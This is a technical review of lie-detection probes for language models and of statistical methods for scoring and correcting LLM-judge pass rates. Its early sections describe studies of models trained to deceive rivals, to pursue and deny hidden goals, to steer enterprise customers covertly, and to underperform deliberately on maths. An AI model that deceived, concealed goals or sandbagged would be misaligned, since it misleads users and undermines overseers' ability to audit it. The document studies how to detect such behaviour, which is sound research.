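*The Truth Was Never Gone*, also from September 2026, describes a simple game that shows why varied training data help. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit to an ally and the opposite value to a rival.

| Speaker | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

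For allies, the last two columns are identical. A probe trained on ally trials to detect the true bit therefore gets the same labels as one trained to detect the prescribed answer, so the two are the same probe. The paper calls this *perfect aliasing*. For rivals, the columns are opposites, so a probe with an AUROC of *a* for the truth has an AUROC of 1 − *a* for the prescribed answer.

The experiment used a Gemma 2 9B model that had learned from rewards to deceive rivals and did so on every rival trial tested. A final-layer probe fitted only on ally trials had an average AUROC for truth of 0.006 on rival trials. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial, using the same layer, scored 1.000, so the first probe's low score doesn't show that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

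Adding rival trials worked because a probe that followed the prescribed answer would mislabel all of them. Combining the prescribed answer with the speaker's role would not help either, because the true bit equals the prescribed answer for allies and its opposite for rivals, and no weighted sum of answer and role can reproduce that pattern. The probe had to find other information about the bit. Forced-opposite questions have a similar effect on probes that would otherwise rely on obedience.

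The repaired probe also had about twice as many training examples, which may account for some of the gain. It needed labelled examples of deception, which an auditor may not have for a model that nobody has caught deceiving. The prompt stated the secret bit, so the probe may have detected a retained copy of it. In another version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. There the probe stayed at chance up to layer 16 and rose to 1.000 in later layers, which suggests that it was not just detecting a copied token. However, none of the models deceived reliably in that version.

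Testing a probe on additional honest answers won't expose the problem. For Llama 3.1 8B, a probe fitted under one prompt and another fitted under a reference prompt both classified every held-out ally trial correctly. On the same rival trials, the first probe had an AUROC for truth of 0.080, while the reference probe had one of 0.986.

### The same denial from two models

Larger and more varied training sets have produced stronger evidence for lie detection than *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), which tested four detectors on 31 open-weight models prompted to lie. All four detectors worked better on more capable models. The team then trained 13 models to hide something and deny it. The models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write before replying, showed that they still held the belief they were denying.

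On these models, the median balanced accuracies of the three detectors based on activations or log-probabilities fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so random guessing would score 0.50. A language model that read the chain of thought reached 0.82, partly because the team had chosen models whose beliefs were visible in it.

In October 2026, Hollinsworth and colleagues released FIBS, a set of 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain knowing falsehoods, from 28 sources. In many transcripts, the user asks whether an earlier answer was accurate and the assistant replies yes or no. Both the earlier answer and the reply may be honest or deceptive, so one can't tell from an earlier lie whether the reply is also false. Nearly all the labels depend only on the transcript or on well-known facts.

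The team then tested probes trained on FIBS on introspective falsehoods. They used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues, each of which had learned to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. In the clearest test, two models denied having the same goal, but only one of them had it and was lying. With the chains of thought removed, a probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995, flagging 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. This probe was a small transformer that drew on several layers and many tokens, so it had more capacity than a linear probe. Differences in wording can account for part of the success of many other probes, but a text-only classifier can't tell apart two denials with the same wording.

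The team also compared each model's denials of its own goal with its denials of goals it didn't have. A probe that only recognised a particular model would fail this test, just as one that only recognised certain goals would fail the test with two models. AUROCs were between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two that hid a belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 for one that deliberately did badly on mathematics questions in English.

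The probe may instead detect a trace left by training a model to deny a goal. Results from one model are limited evidence against this. The model steers enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud company but behaves normally with free users. At a threshold that flagged 2% of honest denials, the probe flagged 94% of the model's false denials to enterprise customers and 2% of its denials to free users. The weights were the same in both cases, so the probe wasn't simply recognising a model with a hidden goal. But the model had learned to deny the goal only with enterprise customers, so the trace could also appear only in those conversations.

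Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona for free users doesn't "believe" it has the goal. They explain the mathematics model's result similarly, and the probe's AUROC on that model rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. They cross-checked this explanation with activation oracles, and it may be right. But if a low score counts as evidence that a model lacks the belief, the experiment can't show whether the probe missed a lie.

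The team also got a similar result without a probe. They asked each model "Did you respond truthfully?" and calculated a simple score from the log-probabilities of an admission and a denial. The score's median AUROC across the eight models was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. It's also unclear how much the larger dataset helped, because the team kept only lies that a chain-of-thought monitor had flagged and used a different measure from Cooney and colleagues.

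### Evidence that a probe tracks belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set four requirements, each of which a representation can meet to varying degrees. *Accuracy* means the representation is mostly right about facts the model should have learned. *Coherence* means it gives consistent results for negations, combinations and rewordings. *Uniformity* means one method of reading it works across subjects. *Use* means the model relies on it as it would on a belief when producing output.

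The hardest thing to show is that a model uses a hidden state as a belief. In one example, a model's hidden state represents the fact that umbrellas keep people dry, and the model recommends taking one in the rain. If researchers push that state towards "false" and the model then recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably using the fact as a belief. This test is broader than Marks and Tegmark's, which asked for a verdict of TRUE or FALSE.

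Adding an accurate probe's direction to a model's hidden states can do little to change its answers. In the secret-bit game, adding the successful probe's direction to the reward-trained Gemma model's hidden states made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful. In a version that only had instructions to deceive, the ally-trained direction changed answers more than the successful one, although it was worse at detecting the truth.

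A model's behaviour can provide evidence that doesn't depend on a probe. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) inserted false claims into a model's replies, then checked whether the model defended the claims when challenged and whether it reasoned from them afterwards. They also measured how far training had moved truth-probe scores for false claims, on a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones. The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B.

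| Training | Defended the claim | Reasoned from it | Rise in probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogues in the voice of a historical figure | 14% | 35% | 0.05 |
| Deeper character training | 62% | 70% | 0.12 |
| Training that caused broad misalignment | 56% | 82% | 0.28 |

All three measures suggest that ordinary role-play training barely changes beliefs. Their results conflict for the other two methods, perhaps because the last row involves different claims, and its probe score covers only the claims about historical atrocities.

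Behaviour that depends on a belief, in a task that doesn't ask about it, is even better evidence that a model holds that belief. For example, one of Cooney and colleagues' models denied knowing the user's gender but used feminine endings when translating the user's sentences into French. A strong test of a probe would establish a belief in this way, compare identically worded denials from models that do and don't hold it, and vary likelihood and compliance independently of truth.

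Cooney and colleagues point out that researchers can label a statement as a lie only if they have another way to detect what the model believes, so any such test covers only lies that can be identified without the detector. Cooney and colleagues think a detector may still be useful as one auditing tool among several, even if it responds to something correlated with lying. A claim such as "this model does not have goal G, with 95% confidence" needs much stronger evidence.

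The best FIBS result comes close to that figure in theory. If half of all denials were lies and the probe caught 94% of them with 3% false alarms, an unflagged denial would have about a 6% chance of being a lie. This assumes the error rates would be the same for an untested model, and the results for the mathematics model show that they may not be.

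## How pass and fail verdicts are scored and validated

In the clearest FIBS test, the probe caught 94% of lies and raised false alarms on 3% of honest denials. If half of all denials are lies, 97% of the denials it flags are lies, but that share falls to 24% if only one denial in a hundred is a lie. This is because false alarms on honest denials then outnumber the lies it catches. The same arithmetic applies to every pass-or-fail check, whether its score comes from a cited passage, a token probability or a hidden state.

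### From a score to a verdict

Suppose a verifier scores how well the cited evidence supports each of 1,000 claims, and 20 of the claims are actually unsupported. Whoever runs the check chooses a threshold, passes every claim that scores above it and flags the rest. A *confusion table* counts the four possible outcomes.

| | Passed | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 882 | 98 | 980 |
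| Unsupported | 4 | 16 | 20 |

The verifier's sensitivity is 882/980, or 0.90, and its specificity is 16/20, or 0.80. Its accuracy is 89.8%, lower than the 98% a program would get by passing every answer. Balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, ranks the verifier higher, at 0.85 to the program's 0.50.

But balanced accuracy doesn't show what the check is like to use. Someone who reviews all 114 flagged claims finds 16 real problems, so 86% of the work is wasted. Moving the threshold changes the problem without removing it. If the scores of supported and unsupported claims follow bell curves of equal width, this verifier has an AUROC of about 0.93, and its other thresholds give results like these:

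| Supported claims flagged | Unsupported claims caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.4% | 17 of 20 | 141 | 11% |
| 10% | 16 of 20 | 98 | 14% |
| 1% | 8 of 20 | 10 | 44% |

A check with an AUROC of 0.93 can therefore still either miss most failures or raise far more false alarms than true ones. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports that one detector with an AUROC of 0.879 gave 12 false alerts for every true one when 2% of cases were attacks.

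AUROC still has advantages. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) uses it because it requires no threshold and doesn't depend on how common failures are, which makes results from different datasets easier to compare. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses it to compare how well two kinds of internal representation separate lies from true statements, and leaves limits on false alarms to later work. That is reasonable for testing whether a signal exists, but it doesn't show that the signal is usable.

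In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) measured how much detection drops when false alarms are strictly limited. A fine-tuned Llama model reasoned about whether an answer was faithful to its source before giving a verdict. Averaged over six datasets, it caught 82.9% of unfaithful answers at its ordinary threshold and wrongly flagged 17.3% of faithful ones. When the researchers limited false alarms to 1%, it caught 35.4% of unfaithful answers, and only 5.0% on questions about company finances.

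Reasoning caused part of this loss. It pushed the model's probabilities towards 0 or 1 even when the verdict was wrong, and no threshold can separate a confident error from an equally confident correct verdict. In one example from a related safety task, the probability that a harmless message was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned. Reasoning improved a safety classifier's overall accuracy, but reduced the share of unsafe text it caught at a 1% false-alarm rate from 40.0% to 13.8%. Combining the scores from both modes recovered most of the benefits of each.

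### Choosing a threshold and a judge

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend choosing the threshold that maximises *Youden's J*:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

J is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect verifier. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2, so both metrics rank verifiers in the same order. The argument for J is that it shows how much a verifier's errors shrink the measured difference between two systems. If the systems' true pass rates differ by 10 percentage points and the verifier has the same error rates on both, the measured rates differ by 10 × J points. With a J of 0.6, the measured difference is 6 points, which is harder to distinguish from sampling noise.

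Collot and colleagues compared two judges on 1,000 responses, of which 83 broke a safety rule. Judge A caught 63 violations with 133 false alarms, and judge B caught 47 with 69. B has higher accuracy (0.90 against 0.85), but A has higher balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75). A is the better choice for measuring how systems differ. For a person who has to review every flag, A catches 16 more violations but raises 64 more false alarms, and whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm a missed violation would do.

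The threshold that maximises J has the same limitation. In the example with 1,000 claims, that threshold (first row of the second table) gives 141 false alarms and 17 catches. By design, J ignores how rare failures are, so it suits measurement better than review.

Two judges can also have the same balanced accuracy but tend to make opposite errors. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), two judges had almost identical balanced accuracies (about 0.83) on one type of hallucination. One wrongly flagged 3.2% of clean cases and missed 31.5% of hallucinations. The other, GPT-6 Sol, wrongly flagged 28.8% of clean cases and missed 5.9% of hallucinations. Balanced accuracy alone doesn't show this difference, which matters most to a user.

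Whichever rule researchers use, they need to set the threshold on different labelled examples from the ones they use to report results. How they calculate the threshold can also change the results. When Cooney and colleagues rebuilt an earlier lie probe, they could reproduce its published results only by following the original code, which appeared to differ from the paper. The paper described averaging the probe's scores over each reply and choosing a threshold that flagged 1% of honest replies. The code instead pooled the scores of all tokens from all replies and used the 99th percentile as the threshold.

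### Whether pass rates from different studies can be compared

Goo and colleagues got rates from about 3% to about 18% when they used five verifiers on the same outputs, and the verifiers also disagreed about individual citations. The researchers ran three of them on 300 citations and measured each pair's agreement on flags as twice the number of citations both flagged, divided by the total number of flags from the two. The published percentages imply that AttrScore, a small model trained to check attribution, flagged about 13 citations and that DeBERTa, an entailment classifier, flagged about 53. Both flagged 9 of the same citations, so their agreement was 18/66, or 0.27. Across the three pairs, agreement on flags ranged from 0.27 to 0.30. Agreement on passes, measured the same way, ranged from 0.90 to 0.96, but high agreement on passes is easy to reach when nearly all citations pass.

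Part of the disagreement arises because some checkers are stricter than others. Even if DeBERTa had flagged all 13 citations that AttrScore flagged, their agreement would have been only 26/66, or 0.39. But AttrScore and GPT-4o flagged similar numbers of citations, about 13 and 20, and both flagged only 5 of the same ones. A shared threshold wouldn't reconcile them, because they disagree about which citations are bad.

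Goo and colleagues attribute the spread in rates to strict verifiers rejecting good citations. They base this on SciFact, a set of scientific claims paired with passages, where people have judged whether each passage supports its claim. The table shows each verifier's results on 208 of these pairs, the lowest rate of unsupported citations it could report given its errors on those pairs, and the rate it did report on the 300 citations, where the paper gives one.

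| Verifier | Sensitivity | Specificity | Lowest possible rate | Rate on 300 citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore | 0.90 | 0.54 | 10% | 4% |
| OpenScholar's own checker | 0.50 | 0.92 | 50% | |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.92 | 54% | 7% |
| RAGAS | 0.30 | 0.96 | 70% | |
| DeBERTa | 0.25 | 0.97 | 75% | 18% |

The lowest possible flag rate is one minus the sensitivity. A verifier with a sensitivity of 0.25 flags 75% of citations when all of them are good, and more when some are bad. DeBERTa flagged 18%, so it can't have had a sensitivity of 0.25 on these citations. The same holds for GPT-4o. AttrScore is less clear, because its sensitivity was 0.94 on a second set of 802 SciFact pairs. That would put its lowest possible flag rate at 6%, which is within sampling error of the observed 4%.

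The error rates on SciFact therefore can't have produced the rates seen in deployment. The deployed citations were probably easier to approve, since models often paraphrase the passage they cite, while SciFact's claims need more interpretation. Strict verifiers may still have rejected many good citations, but nobody labelled the deployed citations by hand, so the share of false alarms in the gap between 4% and 18% is unknown.

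A verifier's results depend on its prompt and on how much of each passage it is given, so naming the verifier isn't quite enough either. With a different prompt, AttrScore's specificity on the 802 pairs rose from 0.48 to 0.72, but its sensitivity fell from 0.94 to 0.87. Goo and colleagues also warn that showing a verifier only the start of each passage, a common shortcut, raises the apparent rate of unsupported citations several times over.

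Researchers who defend automatic scoring reply that most studies need a ranking of systems, not an absolute rate. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with human assessors on citations from 45 systems. Both labelled each citation as full, partial or no support, and they chose the same label for only 56% of 6,742 citations. Assessors labelled 35% of the citations as no support, while GPT-4o gave that label to 18%. Yet their rankings of the systems correlated (Kendall's tau above 0.79), so they put about nine in ten pairs of systems in the same order.

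*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) similarly found that replacing the judge that labels answers as hallucinated hardly changed the rankings of the uncertainty measures. The rankings under the two judges had correlations of 0.906 to 0.995, although the judges agreed on only 72% of responses for one model.

Both results support rankings within a study, where one judge scored the systems or methods under one protocol. They don't help a reader compare a rate of 5% in one paper with 15% in another, because the two papers may differ only in their judges.

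### Juries of models and human labels

When judges disagree, one option is to take a majority vote. If nine judges are each right 70% of the time and err independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested the independence assumption by having nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another. The study used the majority choice of 100 people as the correct label for each item.

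The models tended to fail on the same items. Kohli measured the average correlation φ between two judges' errors and converted it to a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, this gives 2.18. The jury was 72.0% accurate on the main dataset, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the jury by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected for independent judges. Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much, because the pair with the most similar errors was a Claude model and a Gemini model.

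Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. But on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges still amounted to only 2.67 effective votes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found no clear advantage for juries on any of seven sets of graded answers. In a comparison with stronger judges, the paper examined 83 cases where Jev, the model that returns probabilities over fixed options, had been confidently wrong. The median score of three language models matched Jev's wrong answer in 82 of them.

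Using a jury protects against an unlucky choice of judge, an advantage these comparisons leave out. An engineer can't tell which judge is best without human labels, and Kohli notes earlier evidence that juries beat the average judge. Comparing judges can also expose faults before people spend time on labelling. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) used five judges to score an AI coach for dental hygiene students. It found cut-off replies and a judge whose hallucination flags no other judge confirmed. No expert had graded the replies, so the study couldn't show whether that judge was wrong or had caught errors the others missed.

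Human labels can settle such questions, but they also contain errors. Thakur and colleagues had another person reassess 537 of the citations, and that person agreed more with GPT-4o (a kappa of 0.27) than with the original assessors (0.07). When assessors could see GPT-4o's verdict before giving their own, their exact agreement with it rose from 56% to 72%, probably as much because the verdict influenced them as because they judged better. Labels for validating a judge should therefore come from people who haven't seen its verdicts, and ideally from more than one person per item.

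Goo and colleagues conclude that a jury of models has no reference point for how strict to be, since the majority can be too strict or too lenient. This seems right for measuring a rate. A vote can smooth out individual judges' random mistakes, but only labels from outside the jury can reveal mistakes its members share.

### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

If researchers know how often a judge errs, they can correct the pass rate it reports without knowing which verdicts are wrong. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this method in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models used as judges.

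Let θ be the true pass rate, q₁ the judge's sensitivity and q₀ its specificity. The judge passes a share q₁ of the good answers and, by mistake, a share 1 − q₀ of the bad ones. The rate it reports is therefore

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Collecting the terms in θ gives p = θ(q₀ + q₁ − 1) + (1 − q₀), and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

The denominator is Youden's J, and the correction requires it to be above zero.

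Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 passes 66% of 1,000 answers. The corrected rate is (0.66 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.36 / 0.6 = 0.60. This matches the counts, because if 600 answers are good and 400 are bad, the judge passes 540 of the good ones and 120 of the bad ones, or 660 in total.

This judge overstates the pass rate whenever the true rate is below 75% and understates it above 75%. The measured difference between a poor system and a very good one is therefore smaller than the true difference.

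### The interval and the labels it needs

In practice, researchers have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a *calibration set*, a sample of answers that people and the judge have both labelled. The uncertainty in those estimates carries over to the corrected rate. With n answers judged by the model alone, m₁ good calibration answers and m₀ bad ones, the variance is approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

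and the 95% confidence interval is θ plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this. Lee and colleagues use a version with small adjustments that make it more reliable for small samples.

For the example with 100 good and 100 bad calibration answers, the three terms in the top line are 0.00022, 0.00034 and 0.00032, which give an interval of 0.60 ± 0.10. An interval that ignored the judge's errors would run from 0.63 to 0.69 and exclude the true value. Judging more answers narrows the interval only slightly, because only the first term depends on n. Even with unlimited answers, the interval would be ± 0.08.

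Lee and colleagues say about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 0.1 wide when the same judge passes 30% of answers. That case is unusually favourable because a judge with a specificity of 0.7 would pass 30% of answers if all of them were bad, so the corrected rate is zero and the interval can't extend below zero. For the judge that passes 66%, the formula requires about 560 labels for an interval that narrow.

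When the judge passes most answers, the result depends mainly on its sensitivity, so researchers should label more good answers than bad. Lee and colleagues suggest labeling a pilot of about ten answers of each kind to estimate the judge's two error rates, then choosing how many of each to label based on the ratio between those rates and the share of answers the judge passes.

Researchers with 200 labels could also estimate the pass rate from those labels alone. For a true rate of 0.60, a random sample of 200 gives an interval of ± 0.07, which is narrower than the corrected judge's interval even with unlimited answers. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when the judge is worth using. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.85, and the true rate must not be close to 0 or 1. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for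 the better of two replies, met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

### Reusing a calibration set

Reusing one set of labels across many evaluations lowers the labelling cost of each. Lee and colleagues show that their correction removes one obstacle to reuse, because it works even when the calibration answers have a different pass rate from the answers under test. It requires only that the judge's error rate on good answers, and its error rate on bad answers, be the same in both sets.

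A popular alternative, *prediction-powered inference*, lacks this property. It takes the judge's pass rate on the test answers and adds the average difference between human and judge labels in the calibration set. If half the calibration answers are good, the judge in the example passes 60% of that set, which is 10 points too high. Subtracting those 10 points from the judge's 66% pass rate on the test answers gives 56%, but the true rate is 60%.

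*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, May 2026) warns against using this property to share one calibration set across models, because a judge may find one model's mistakes harder to spot than another's. Suppose two models are both right 60% of the time, but the judge's specificity is 0.7 for model A and 0.5 for model B, perhaps because B's wrong answers are more persuasive. The judge passes 74% of B's answers. Correcting that figure with A's error rates gives 73%, so B seems 13 points better than A even though they are equally accurate. The error from such a mismatch grows as J shrinks, because the correction divides by J.

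Fiedler found a real case in biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, where Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows the results of applying different methods to the verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large.

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3 (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared labels | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
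| Correction with separate labels for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference with separate labels | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong conclusion worse without indicating any uncertainty. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The last method correctly identified which model was ahead but overstated the lead. It works better with a weak judge because the version Fiedler used gives the judge's verdicts less weight as J falls and relies more on the human labels.

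A shared correction can still mislead when a check finds J similar for both models. In mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate and the interval for the difference in J included zero, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

The two papers recommend different estimators because they address different changes. The Rogan-Gladen correction is safer when the pass rate changes but the judge's behaviour doesn't, as when the same system answers an easier batch of questions. Prediction-powered inference is safer when researchers can label a random sample of answers from each system, because it doesn't assume that the judge has the same error rates for every system. Labelling such a sample is the better approach for comparing models.

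Error rates borrowed from another dataset can fail badly. Applying the Rogan-Gladen correction to the citations that Goo and colleagues audited, with error rates from SciFact, gives impossible support rates of 114% for AttrScore, 226% for GPT-4o and 361% for DeBERTa. Error rates that were wrong by less would give a believable number, and the mistake would be harder to notice.

### A guarantee on the failures a check catches

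A corrected rate describes a whole set of answers, so it doesn't show which ones to review. Goo and colleagues address this with *split conformal prediction*, a method for choosing a threshold with a known chance of catching each failure. They call the resulting system a guard.

The method needs a set of n citations that people have labelled unsupported. The verifier scores them, with low scores meaning little support, and a program sorts the scores from lowest to highest. For a tolerated miss rate α, it takes the score at rank

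k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. It then flags every new citation that scores at or below that value. With n = 99 and α = 0.1, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th lowest score.

To prove this, suppose a new unsupported citation is *exchangeable* with the 99 known ones, meaning that every ordering of the 100 is equally likely. Its score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The guard catches it if it ranks among the lowest 90, which has a 90/100 chance. In general the chance is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α because k was rounded up. Ties can only raise this chance, since the guard also flags scores equal to the threshold. Without ties, the chance is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), as *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) states for the general method, so the threshold isn't much stricter than necessary.

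The proof doesn't assume anything about how the scores are distributed or how good the verifier is, so even a useless verifier would meet the guarantee, by flagging about 90% of all citations. The adjustment from n to n + 1 matters for small samples. In Goo and colleagues' tests, with 25 known failures and a target of 90%, a threshold at the ordinary 90th percentile caught 85% of new failures, while the conformal threshold caught 92%. With fewer than nine known failures, k is larger than n, so the only way to guarantee 90% is to flag every citation.

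The 90% catch rate is an average over possible calibration sets. A threshold from a single set with 99 known failures could catch anywhere from about 83% to 95% of failures. The guarantee doesn't cover how many flags are right or how many unflagged citations are bad, both of which depend on how common failures are. It also doesn't cover whether a claim is true, only whether the cited source supports it.

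### When the guarantee fails to transfer

The weak point is the assumption that the calibration failures are exchangeable with the failures being tested. Goo and colleagues built their calibration failures by pairing answers with other passages from the same research paper. These were easy to reject, with an average score of 0.20. SciFact's unsupported claims averaged 0.50 and are harder to reject because the passage is on the right topic but contradicts the claim. A threshold set to catch 90% of the easy failures caught only 37% of the 71 hard ones. Raising the target to 98% increased this to 61%.

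Setting the threshold on the hard failures restored the 90% catch rate, but the guard then flagged about 46% of deployed citations, compared with 3% to 6% for the study's two research systems at the original threshold. The review workload had therefore been small partly because the calibration set was easy. Real citation errors are probably between the easy and hard failures in difficulty.

Goo and colleagues advise users to label at least 200 flagged citations from their own system and recalculate the threshold. Taken literally, this advice can't fix a threshold that is too low. Every flagged citation scored at or below the old threshold, so the sample would exclude the failures the guard missed, and the new threshold could never be higher. The labelled failures have to come from a random sample of all citations. If 5% of citations are unsupported, finding 200 failures means labelling about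 4,000 citations.

*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same fragility in a related method, which deletes low-scoring claims from an answer so that everything left is true with a chosen probability. When the calibration claims came from GPT-4 and the test claims from a smaller model, the share of fully true answers fell below the target, most of all in mathematics. Replacing some true claims with plausible false ones also lowered this share sharply. Adding the same proportion of false claims to the calibration set brought the share back to the target, but the method then deleted every claim from many more answers.

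An answer with no claims counts as fully true, so the method can meet its target by deleting every claim. Chen and colleagues therefore also report how many answers keep at least one claim and how many still contain enough to answer the question. A guard that flags citations instead of deleting them avoids empty answers, but the flagged citations take time to review.

### What a report of a pass rate should state

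Fiedler gives a checklist for evaluations that use a language model as a judge, and Goo and colleagues add requirements for citations. Together with the problems described above, they suggest that a report should state:

- what counts as one item and as a pass, including the treatment of partial support, uncited sentences and replies that a program can't read
- the verifier's name and version, its prompt and threshold, and how much of each source it receives
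- the uncorrected pass rate and the number of items
- sensitivity and specificity, with the number of human labels behind each, where the labelled items came from and whether the labellers had seen the verifier's verdicts
- the corrected rate, the method of correction, and an interval that includes the uncertainty from the calibration set
- for a comparison of systems, whether each had its own calibration labels, and how far J differs between them
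- for a check that flags items for review, the share of flags that proved right and how common failures were

Fiedler adds that when J is low or differs clearly between systems, researchers should weaken their claim rather than look for the estimator that gives the most favourable number.

The main result for the judge in the worked example would take three sentences: "The judge passed 660 of 1,000 answers. On 100 good and 100 bad answers from the same system, labelled by people who had not seen the judge's verdicts, the judge had a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70. The corrected pass rate is 60%, with a 95% interval from 50% to 70%."
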